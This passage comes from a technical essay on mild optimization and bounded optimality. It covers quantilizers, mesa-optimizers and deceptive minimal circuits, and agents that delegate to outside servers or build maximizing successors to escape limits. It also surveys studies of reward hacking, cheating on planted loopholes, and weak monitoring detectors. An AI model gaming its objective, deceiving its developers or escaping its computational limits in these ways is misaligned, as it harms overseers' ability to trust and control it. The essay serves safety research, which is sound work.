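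The threshold sets the score a program must reach, but the amount of selection depends on how many programs reach it. On a harder task fewer programs would pass, so the same threshold would apply more pressure, and the designer might notice only that the search was taking longer. The delay helps the designer estimate q, the chance that a draw passes, because the search takes 1/q draws on average. A designer who stops after ten draws, accepting nothing if none has passed, keeps the selection under about 3.3 bits, whatever the threshold. But raising the threshold to get better results has the same effect as lowering q. The program that passes may also be a satisficer that goes on to build a maximizer, and the threshold does nothing to rule this out.

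### Setting the strength from measured errors

A proposal known as soft optimization derives the strength from evidence about the objective. The designer measures how far the stated objective differs from real worth across ordinary behaviour, and then looks for the way of choosing that has the best worst case, given an error of that size. If the evidence is a limit k on the average overestimate, the answer is a quantilizer, and q is the value that maximizes

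average score at q − k/q.

In the engineers' case, the exploit's score is 1.9 too high and one program in a hundred contains it, so k is 0.019. The formula gives a guaranteed worth of 0.50 at q = 100%, 0.66 at 40%, 0.53 at 10% and −1 at 1%. The designer would choose 40%, the best setting in the table, without knowing which programs contain the exploit. With other kinds of evidence, the best rule may also avoid the programs with the very highest scores if those scores are too uncertain.

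Tuning for performance does less damage here, because the legitimate way to get more selection is to reduce the error. But the designer has to estimate k. If she checks the real worth of 100 programs, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the exploit. In that case she estimates k as zero, the formula then gives as much selection as possible, and she gets the exploit. A cautious designer would add a margin for what the sample may have missed, but that sacrifices some of the score, and the margin is easy to cut when competitors have none.

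### Aspirations

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) replaces the maximum with a target region. The user specifies several quantities and the acceptable range of expected totals. One example is an order for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. Getting more fruit or a lower price doesn't make the result better.

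The agent plans with a model of its environment. It first finds a few reference policies whose results surround a point in the target region, so that it can reach that point by mixing them. At each step it picks one action freely and some others that would move the totals in different directions. It then sets the probabilities to make the free choice as likely as possible while keeping the expected result within the target, and passes a shifted and possibly smaller target to the next step. If the target covers only one quantity, the agent mixes its free choice with one action that would move the total in the opposite direction.

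The freedom to choose among adequate actions leaves room for safety criteria, such as avoiding side effects. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing even these criteria, and suggest making safer actions more likely without always taking the safest. They regard choosing randomly among adequate actions as a safety measure in itself, since a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

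A designer could choose programs by the same principle, with a target of 0.6 to 0.75 for the average score. The exploit, which scores 0.9, would fail, and r3 would pass. But because the target applies to an average, a mixture that runs the exploit two-thirds of the time and r1 the rest would also pass, with a score of 0.67 and a real worth of −0.6. An exploit that scored 0.7 would pass on its own. The method also still involves some maximization, because it uses an argmax to find its reference policies. With one quantity, these are the policies that maximize and minimize it. The user sets the strength of selection by choosing the target, and can restore full selection pressure by moving the target to the highest achievable score.

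### Who sets the strength

Each of these methods has a setting whose value someone or something has to choose. If a designer tries many values and keeps the one with the highest score, the whole procedure is a maximizer again. Quantilizing over the settings instead still requires choosing a value of q for that step.

Demski has explored systems that quantilize over improved versions of themselves, including the base distribution and the objective. *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) requires that people be able to correct every part of the system that can adapt, with no separate top level that is immune to feedback. His earlier model failed this test, and he had begun to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. A more modest version would begin with a trusted system and consider only small changes to it, which is safe if disastrous changes are rare among small ones.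 But selection accumulates over the rounds. Ten rounds at q = 1% could make a particular series of changes up to 10^20 times as likely as without selection, which is about 66 bits of selection.

The regress stops when someone fixes the setting for a reason other than the score. A designer who expects a base distribution to cause a disaster once in a million decisions, and who will accept one in 10,000, can set q at 1% and leave it there even if a lower value would raise the score. The designer can't choose a machine size this way, because nobody can work out the risk from a number of megabytes. The machine's owner also has a standing reason to upgrade it. A larger or faster machine that can still run the old programs at their old speed never lowers the best achievable score, so an owner who judges upgrades by the score alone has no reason to refuse one that is cheap enough.

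## Optimizers inside the program and computation outside the machine

An owner can keep the machine M fixed by refusing every upgrade, but the agent may still not stay mild. The best program for M may itself search for high-scoring plans, and it may get help from computers other than M. Both possibilities matter for the fourth requirement, that an agent stays mild over time and doesn't hand its work to something that optimizes harder.

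### Programs that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap doesn't search for anything. When a learning algorithm produces a model that does search, the algorithm is called the *base optimizer* and the model a *mesa-optimizer*.

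A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one the base optimizer used to select it. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which from its results until it meets a blue door.

Exact bounded optimality rules out some of these mistakes, because the score averages over every environment the designer has in mind. If 1% of the mazes have blue doors, an agent that looks for red things succeeds at most 99% of the time, and an agent that looks for doors can do better. But the better agent has to run within the machine's limits. If recognizing a door takes 5 seconds, recognizing red takes 1, and the deadline is 4 seconds, the bounded-optimal program looks for red things. A tight limit can therefore favour a cruder objective, though in this case a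 faster machine would correct the objective.

### What tight limits favour

Whether the best program searches depends partly on how varied its task is. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model. A base optimizer has P bits of optimization to spend on a task with N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can tune the program's responses to each situation, which divides the effort by N, or it can build a program that does x bits of optimization for itself in whatever situation it meets. Building such a program takes f(x) bits. The total applied to each situation is

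(P − f(x))/N + x,

and the base optimizer chooses the x that makes this largest. For illustration, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x².

| Situations (N) | Best x | Tuning per situation | Total bits per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Nearly all the optimization happens at design time when there are few situations, and all of it happens at run time when there are 200. Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as a toy with many questionable assumptions, but they note that x is capped because a program can search only as far as its computing power allows. If M is so slow that it has time to compare only about a million plans, x can't exceed 20. In the last row, the base optimizer then does best with 20 bits of search and 48 bits of tuning, for a total of 68 instead of 100.

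Tight memory can have the opposite effect. Suppose a program must get through one maze with 10,000 unpredictable left or right turns. A list of the turns takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, while a program that can search for a way through any maze might take 300 bytes. Only the search program fits on a machine with a kilobyte for programs, but a machine with plenty of memory and only enough time to look up the next turn has to use the list. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues expect penalties on a program's length to favour mesa-optimizers and penalties on its running time to disfavour them.

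*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that the case for short programs has misled people about neural networks. Human programmers write short programs because their time is limited, and the shortest program for a problem is often a search. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, instead adjusts a large computation whose number of steps and working memory are already fixed. Search uses up steps and memory that could run a better policy, so training may well produce a bundle of rules of thumb. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Some readers thought its notion of search too narrow, because it covers comparing many candidates but not how people mostly solve hard problems, by analogy and by breaking them into parts.

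Bounded optimality fixes both time and memory. The 8-megabyte chess computer can't store a reply to every position or search to the end of the game, so its best program probably uses stored rules of thumb to guide a limited search.

### Direct and amortised optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes direct from amortised optimization. A direct optimizer works out its response to each new situation at run time, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of moves. An amortised optimizer applies a learned mapping from situations to good responses, so the work of learning that mapping is spread over all its later uses. Many strong systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, uses learned judgements to make its search more efficient.

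With more computing power, a direct optimizer can search further, and its behaviour may depart arbitrarily far from anything it has done before. An amortised optimizer uses the extra power to model its training data more closely, so it tends to stay near familiar behaviour. For this reason, amortised systems are likely to be much safer, according to the essay.

Whether it is reassuring that a program only stores responses depends on where those responses come from. If they imitate careful people, staying close to the stored responses is a form of restraint. But if a designer keeps whichever responses score highest, some may be exploits, which the program can use without any search at run time. Even so, unlike a direct optimizer, the program can't invent a new exploit when it meets a situation nobody prepared it for.

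In these terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that has formed inside an amortised one. According to the essay, this would be difficult within a single pass through a network, which has a fixed number of steps, but possible across several passes if the model can write down intermediate results and read them back. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the broader claim that mesa-optimizers can form whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, even one that only learns to predict the next word.

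### Can the smallest circuit hide an optimizer?

A program with no computing power to spare might have no room for an optimizer with aims of its own. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in *Open question*, where he called such an optimizer a daemon. It predicts well only because it has realized that good predictors survive selection, and it may stop when conditions change. Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. (A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, so its size limits both what it stores and how much it computes.)

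He suspected that the smallest circuit for a task can't contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether predicting well serves its purposes, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict well. This is hard to prove because the useful gates may be mixed in with the gates used for scheming, or even cryptographically scrambled, and then no efficient procedure could turn the daemon into the smaller circuit.

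Evan Hubinger replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that for some tasks the smallest circuit may well be deceptive. Consider a task made up of many learning problems, such as classifying an image after seeing some labelled examples. A circuit could store the answer to every problem, but it would have to grow with the number of problems, while a learning procedure stays the same size. If each stored answer took 100 gates and a learning procedure took a million, the learning procedure would be smaller once there were more than 10,000 problems. The smallest circuit would then train and run a separate model for each problem. That model needn't be small or fast, because the fastest way to find a good model may produce a slow one. The model may therefore have room for deception even though the circuit that trained it has none.

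One reader doubted that learning would ever be the most efficient method, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a program that solves the problem directly, and that such a program, if it exists, might be faster. Another pointed out that the formal proof doesn't use the assumption about search. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single combined task is also deceptive. The conclusion therefore rests on two informal premises: that learning is the most efficient way to handle some collection of problems, and that it sometimes produces a deceptive model. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses several proposals for extending the protection to inner models, including one that failed.

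Bounded-optimal programs have less protection against internal optimizers than smallest circuits do. Christiano's question is about the smallest circuit that achieves a fixed level of performance, which rules out unnecessary gates. Bounded optimality fixes the machine instead, and a program can waste computation without penalty if its score stays the same. For example, with an 8-second deadline, the decision rule r3 finishes after 7 seconds. A program that runs r3 and spends the last second on calculations of its own ties with plain r3, provided it still gives the same recommendation in time. Those calculations count against it only if they lower the stated score. Arbital proposes counting the optimizing power of internal daemons towards an agent's total, so that an agent containing a strong one would not pass as mild.

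### Computers beyond the machine

The definition of bounded optimality separates the machine M from the environment E and limits only M. E may contain servers to rent, people to hire, or an idle computer on which the agent can install code it has written. Any computation they do is part of E, so M's speed and memory don't restrict it.

M can run a program that sends the problem to a server and acts on the reply, provided M has a connection and room for the few instructions needed to send a request. If that program has a higher average score, after fees and delays, than the best program that does all its computing on M, then the best local program isn't bounded-optimal.

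The three decision rules show how much difference this can make. With a 4-second deadline, M can finish only r1, which scores 0.2. Suppose a server runs ten times as fast as M, the round trip takes 2 seconds, and the fee is 0.1. The server finishes r3 in 0.7 seconds, so the agent has its recommendation after 2.7 seconds, with a net score of 0.6. But the server can also run the exploit that takes 9 seconds on M. That recommendation arrives after 2.9 seconds with a net score of 0.8, though it is worth −1 to the designer even before the fee. M alone was too slow to run the exploit within 6 seconds. With the server, the exploit meets a 4-second deadline and becomes part of the bounded-optimal program, although M itself has not changed.

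Outside computation doesn't always help. If messages took 3.5 seconds, both replies would come too late, and if the fee were above 0.7, even the exploit would score less than r1. A designer can also leave the agent without a network connection. But these protections depend on E, so the designer has to check E to know whether they hold. Even a mail sorter with no connection may have access to outside computation. If clerks sort the rejected letters by hand, the machine passes a reading problem to people whenever it rejects one.

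Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), consider the separation of agent and environment unrealistic and replace it. They first store the agent's code and memory in the environment, which can then alter them. Next they let the environment do the agent's computing as well. The designer chooses only the initial program π₁, of at most a given length, to maximize an expected value defined by

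V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) [γ_t u(π_≤t) + V(π_≤t)].

Here π_t is whatever the agent has become at step t, π_<t is its history before that step, π_≤t is its history including that step, and ρ gives the probability that the environment turns it into π_t. The function u is the utility of the history so far, γ_t is the weight given to step t, and the sum runs over everything the agent could become.

The length limit applies only to the initial program, π₁. The program can grow later, and the environment determines how much computation it gets. Orseau and Ring give the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells and scores a point for each step that a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart. If defences across the whole grid would protect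 it better, the best initial square would be one that grows into those defences. Under this definition, a small initial program doesn't imply weak optimization later.

Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow AI their framework may be a step back from Russell's, because it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. But their framework more accurately describes an agent with real access to other computers, and it includes no fixed machine that could keep the agent mild.

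### A penalty that guards itself for a while

A designer might discourage outside computation with a penalty on thinking, like the price of a ticket in Kinniment's slot machine. An agent could avoid the penalty by delegating its thinking to something outside the machine, but *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* argues that the penalty itself partly prevents this. Because thinking is penalized, the agent accepts the first plan that is good enough, so it may never find a plan to delegate.

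Suppose one plan in five is good enough to end the search, and one in 5,000 is a plan to delegate, which scores very well. An agent that searched exhaustively would delegate at its first decision, while one that takes the first good-enough plan it finds has a 0.1% chance of delegating at each decision.

The protection weakens as the agent makes more decisions. Over 100 decisions, the chance that the agent delegates at least once is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. Over 1,000 it is about 63%, and over 5,000 it is more than 99%. Kinniment notes that once an agent has fully escaped the penalty, it goes back to maximizing. To keep the chance of escape below 1% over 1,000 decisions, the designer would need to reduce the chance at each decision to about one in 100,000. Limiting the number of decisions would also help.

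A partial escape from the penalty on thinking can lead to a full one, because the agent raises its standards when thinking is penalized less. If only one plan in 50 is now good enough, the chance of delegating rises to 1% per decision, and the next 100 decisions carry as much risk as the first 1,000 did. Kinniment warns that the change from mild behaviour to maximizing could therefore be sudden and hard to predict.

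A reader asked why the agent wouldn't build a copy of itself without the penalty. The designer could try to penalize the agent for its successors' thinking too, but Kinniment expects this to be very hard to specify, since the penalty shouldn't cover everything that people think in the future.

The argument also assumes that the agent searches for plans at run time, when searching uses computation. Bounded optimality doesn't require this. If delegating gives the highest average score and the instructions for it fit on M, the best program contains them from the start, so it delegates at its first opportunity instead of having a 0.1% chance of doing so.

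### Rewriting itself on the same machine

Orseau and Ring think it reasonable to read Russell's definition of bounded optimality as including programs that modify themselves. On that reading, a bounded-optimal program, unlike a satisficer, has nothing to gain by rewriting itself as long as it stays on the same machine M.

Everything such a program does, including any rewriting, follows from the initial contents of M's memory and from what it perceives, so its score V(l, M, E) already covers its behaviour after the rewrite. The best program, l_opt, can't raise its average score by rewriting itself. If it could, M could also run a program that acts like l_opt until that point and then makes the change, and this program would score higher than l_opt, which already has the highest score of any program M can run. If M has no room for the instructions that make the change, l_opt can't make it either.

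The argument allows a program to learn. A mail sorter that adapts to local handwriting rewrites part of itself, and the best program already does this if doing so raises the average score more than any other use of the machine would. The argument also allows changes that don't affect the score.

So the agent is stable as a best performer, but not necessarily as a mild one, because the argument covers only what contributes to the score. A similar gap appears in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), which proves that self-modification is harmless for perfectly rational agents if they foresee how a change will affect their later actions and judge the results by their present utility function. A chess agent of this kind wouldn't give itself a utility function that is always satisfied, because it would then win fewer games. But the paper warns that the same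 agent may delete a rule that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. It may likewise delete a rule that makes it mild if the rule lowers its score.

A bounded-optimal program would usually lack such a rule from the start, because a program without it would score higher. For example, if ticket prices sometimes fall, the best ticket-buying program raises its threshold when they do, and doing so is part of its design.

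The argument also covers only the machine M. It gives the agent no reason not to install a maximizer on a faster machine if that raises the score.

### When optimization is slightly imperfect

These results assume exact optimization, over either all policies or all programs for the machine M. Tětek and colleagues studied agents that are allowed small errors. At each step, their agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. It earns between 0 and 1 per step and discounts rewards by a factor of γ for each step of delay, so its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ). An agent is an ε-optimizer if the expected discounted utility of its choice is within ε of the best available.

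If such an agent can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards, valued at that step, can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

up to a factor of γ. The reason is that a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start can therefore approve a change that costs ε/γ^(t−1) later.

For example, let γ be 0.99 and ε be 0.01. The agent can earn at most 100, so its tolerance is one part in 10,000. The bound allows a loss of 0.027 at step 100, about 1.5 at step 500, and a total loss from step 918. With γ at 0.9 and the same ε, it allows a total loss from step 67.

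Errors in knowledge don't grow this way. If a perfect optimizer's utility function is wrong by at most ε per step, the optimizer loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2 out of 100. The optimizer never accepts a change that scores worse under its almost correct utility function.

The growing loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every such agent will suffer it. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that changes have no direct effect on its utility or its surroundings, and that no person steps in to correct it. They also treat the agent as separate from its environment. If the designer really cares less about the future, the late losses hardly matter. The result is worrying if the designer cares about the long run and used discounting only to make the calculation manageable.

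This is a problem for mild agents, because many proposals for mildness have the agent accept options slightly worse than the best, and the same tolerance can let it approve a successor that behaves much worse later. No other program on M scores higher than a bounded-optimal one, so a bounded-optimal program deteriorates only if preventing this would lose more of the discounted score than it saves. But it may fall far short of a perfectly rational agent from the first step, and then the bound guarantees very little about its later performance.

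## Evidence from trained systems

Training ends well short of the best program the hardware could run, so real AI systems are not bounded-optimal, and experiments on them can't show what a bounded-optimal agent would do. They can show whether a system with a flawed objective exploits the flaw less when it has less computation at run time, or when a weaker search produced it. Limiting computation at run time corresponds to using a smaller machine M, but limiting the search that produces the system has no counterpart in the definition of bounded optimality.

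### Bigger networks and longer training

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They used nine flawed rewards across the four tasks and judged the results by a true reward that they did not use in training.

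The main variable was the size of the agent's neural network, which varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task. Size is the nearest thing here to the machine M, since a bigger network can store more and compute more at each step. With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly.

In one traffic task, a neural network drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true aim is short journeys, but the flawed reward measures average speed. Small networks merged the car and slowed the others slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but it left the passengers in the stopped car stuck on the ramp.

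A limit on network size would have prevented that exploit, but larger networks did no harm with the other four rewards. In one version of Riverraid, where the agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, bigger networks steered better and collected more of the true reward.

With one of the same flaws, a Riverraid reward that penalized jerky movement too little, the true reward rose early in training and then fell. Pan and colleagues list this reward as harmless in their tally, which is based mainly on network size. A designer who had tested only larger networks would have missed the problem.

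They also limited how finely the traffic software could adjust a car's acceleration. With finer control, the flawed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. The two rewards were strongly correlated in most of their tasks, so a high correlation would not have been a reliable sign of safety.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

Language models allow a cleaner measure of optimization pressure. Developers often train them against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes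 the language model at design time. The other was best-of-n sampling, here with the proxy as judge, which uses computation at run time without changing the language model.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of optimization by the KL divergence, which is how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows almost in step with the bits of selection. Writing d for its square root, they fitted

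best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in gold score, and α and β depend on the proxy. They chose the first formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Extra run-time sampling past the peak reduces the gain slowly. If the best number of samples were 100, it would take about 5 million to lose the whole gain.

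Network size mattered much less for the language models than in the traffic task. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A likely reason is that the small traffic networks couldn't carry out the exploit, while both language models could already write the kinds of answers that the proxy overrated. Training the proxy on more data helped more reliably, raising the gold score and reducing over-optimization.

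### When more samples stop helping

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out why best-of-N turns harmful. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, they bound the shortfall from a good comparison policy by

C/N + ε√N.

Here C is large if the original model rarely gives the comparison policy's answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error. More samples make it more likely that at least one is good, which shrinks the first term. They also include more of the rare answers that the reward model badly overrates, which increases the second term. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 + 0.1 for 100 samples and 0.001 + 1 for 10,000.

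They then tested four reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows how the accuracy of a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, changed compared with giving a single answer. The last column shows the results for an alternative method that Huang and colleagues designed.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
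| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The same amount of computation was harmful with the weakest reward model and very helpful with the two strongest. Cutting the number of samples for every reward model would avoid the loss in the first row but give up some of the gains in the last two.

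The pessimistic method rejects answers that score below a cut-off. It multiplies the original probability of each remaining answer by a factor that grows in proportion to the score. No answer can therefore become more than a fixed number of times likelier than it originally was, which is also how a quantilizer limits harm. A separate setting determines this factor, so the designer can add samples without making the selection stronger. In best-of-N, the number of samples controls both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. The two are also tied together in an agent limited only by a slow machine. The designer still has to choose the new setting well. Many of the differences between the pessimistic method and best-of-N were also within the margin of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar contrast on GSM8K, where the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then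 fell with more samples, while a cautious variant kept improving.

Less computation isn't always safer. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under best-of-n and some related methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case, a moderate amount of computation can be worse than either a tiny or a large amount.

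In one test by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy agreed with the true reward except on the top 5% of answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. Ten samples have a 40% chance of including at least one of those answers, and 50 samples have a 92% chance. With about 50 or more samples, a softened choice rule tuned to this proxy earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, but tuning it required answers with known true scores. The researchers also point out that if a proxy is always at odds with the true reward, the best policy is not to optimize at all.

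### Charging for tokens

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), developers commonly subtract a length penalty from the reward for a correct answer. This is the closest current equivalent to a fixed penalty for computation time. The length penalty applies during training, but its purpose is to make the finished model compute less.

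A length penalty can itself be a flaw in the objective. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each token subtracts 0.001, and a hard problem takes 1,000 tokens to solve. Solving it earns a net reward of 0, while a ten-token guess that is right one time in five earns 0.19 on average. A bounded-optimal program would therefore guess. *HMPO* (2026) warns that models trained with a simple length penalty similarly tend to produce short, wrong answers. Its remedy is to multiply the accuracy reward by the brevity reward, so that a wrong answer earns nothing however short it is.

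*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that generates search queries. A short chain of thought may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model produced a popular query without using the input. Under a fixed length penalty, continued training removed the reasoning faster than the model could learn to keep its queries relevant without it. Rewarding an exact length would be no better, since the model could reach that length by repeating itself.

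Whether a token penalty discourages an exploit depends on how many tokens the exploit needs. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the reward depended on whether the model's final label was correct. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had no content. This shortcut uses fewer tokens, so a token penalty would have encouraged it.

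*ATLAS* (2026) reports an example of the opposite kind, in which a model earned reward for using special tokens meant to support reasoning about images. When the researchers removed a penalty on overusing these tokens, the model produced up to 18.7 per answer to collect the reward, and its average score on a visual perception test fell from 51.3 to 47.0. They removed only that penalty, so a general penalty on length still applied, but it did not prevent the overuse.

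Tight limits can also make a model rely on cruder signals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point during training, relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting the objective for length didn't stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

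### Cutting the reasoning short

The most direct evidence on what happens to an exploit when the run-time budget shrinks comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025). Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained language models on mathematics and programming problems with planted loopholes. In one version, the prompt contained the correct answer to a mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's identification number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. They also trained comparison models on the same problems without loopholes.

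They then cut each chain of thought at various points, forced the model to answer at once, and recorded how often it still got the reward. Models that had learned a loophole got the reward after only a small part of their reasoning, while honest models needed nearly all of theirs. A cap on reasoning in models like these would have stopped honest solutions first and left the exploits almost intact. This fits the earlier point that an exploit can take little computation to run even if it took a lot to find.

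The length of the full chain of thought did not reveal cheating, because cheating models also wrote long, plausible derivations. One reached a wrong result by its own reasoning and then switched to the leaked answer at the end. Wang and colleagues used the early answers to detect cheating. On mathematics problems with leaked answers, their detector had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a language model that read the reasoning.

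These loopholes were easy to use by design, and the detector relies on cheating being easier than honest work. A cap on reasoning would hinder an exploit that needed long planning as much as an honest solution. The researchers also truncated the models' reasoning only after training, and training under a cap might have changed what the models learned.

### Stopping the search early

A designer can instead limit the search that produces the program. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized flawed rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization grew stronger. They generated the rewards at random, so the figure doesn't measure how often a real designer's reward would fail this way.

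The explanation is geometric. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in it. Optimization first moves in the direction of the flawed reward. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, both rewards increase. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn along it, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

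This suggests a rule for when to stop training. If the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should end once the flawed reward, per unit of change in behaviour, is rising at less than sin θ times its fastest possible rate. For θ = 30°, training stops when the rate falls below half its maximum. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward.

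The stopping rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It guards against the worst true reward consistent with θ, the designer's estimate of the angle between the proxy and true rewards, so it stops while most other possible true rewards would still be rising. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

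Gao and colleagues found that a KL divergence penalty during reinforcement learning worked much like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty just made the model stop sooner.

How far is safe to go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the limit to the amount of human preference data behind the objective. In their model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the proxy comes from M comparisons and the optimized policy has a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

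σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimization can't raise this ceiling and may start to exploit errors in the proxy. The safe budget therefore grows very slowly with data. Five hundred times as many comparisons allow an extra log 500 = 6.2 units of divergence, or about 9 bits.

To test this, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The highest true reward that best-of-N could reach grew in proportion to √(log M), as the theory predicts, though in a few settings log M fitted about as well. The formula does not include computer speed. A faster computer makes the budget easier to use up, but only better information about the objective makes it larger.

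*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI. The two stopping rules don't refute this, because one requires the designer to already know a bound on the reward's error, and the other requires the designer to already know that the data and the errors behave as the model assumes.

### Uniform and targeted limits

The early-stopping rule limits every optimization equally, so it gives up reward even in the four-fifths of cases where the true reward would never have fallen. A developer under competitive pressure would find that hard to accept. Targeted limits, such as pessimistic sampling and the penalty on special tokens in *ATLAS*, give up less reward because they act where the objective is unreliable. But they require someone to know, or be able to estimate, where the objective goes wrong.

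*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, also relies on specific safeguards, with two lines of defence against a model that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Developers first use good oversight to train the model to behave as intended. In case that fails, they monitor the model and restrict what it can access. These restrictions limit the harm a model can do, however hard it optimizes.

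Monitoring is also difficult. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

Restraint that comes from weakness may not last long. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level, and they think it plausible that AI systems will speed up the research that improves them. Their plan assumes that general capabilities won't jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually. Even if that is right, behaviour can change suddenly. The smaller traffic networks all merged the car, and their results gave no sign that a somewhat larger network would leave it on the ramp.

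## Which safety properties a fixed machine secures

A designer would rather know in advance what a fixed machine M guarantees, whichever program is best for it, than discover by testing where the system's behaviour turns bad. A few useful properties follow from the definition of bounded optimality alone. Others need an extra condition, and most of the properties people want from a mild agent don't follow at all.

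### Closeness to the best program

If the stated objective is nearly right for every program, choosing the highest scorer can't go far wrong. Write V(l) for a program's average score on the stated objective and W(l) for its average worth by the designer's real aims. Suppose the two differ by at most e for every program that M can run. Let l_opt be the program with the highest V and l_true the one with the highest W. Then

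W(l_opt) ≥ V(l_opt) − e ≥ V(l_true) − e ≥ W(l_true) − 2e.

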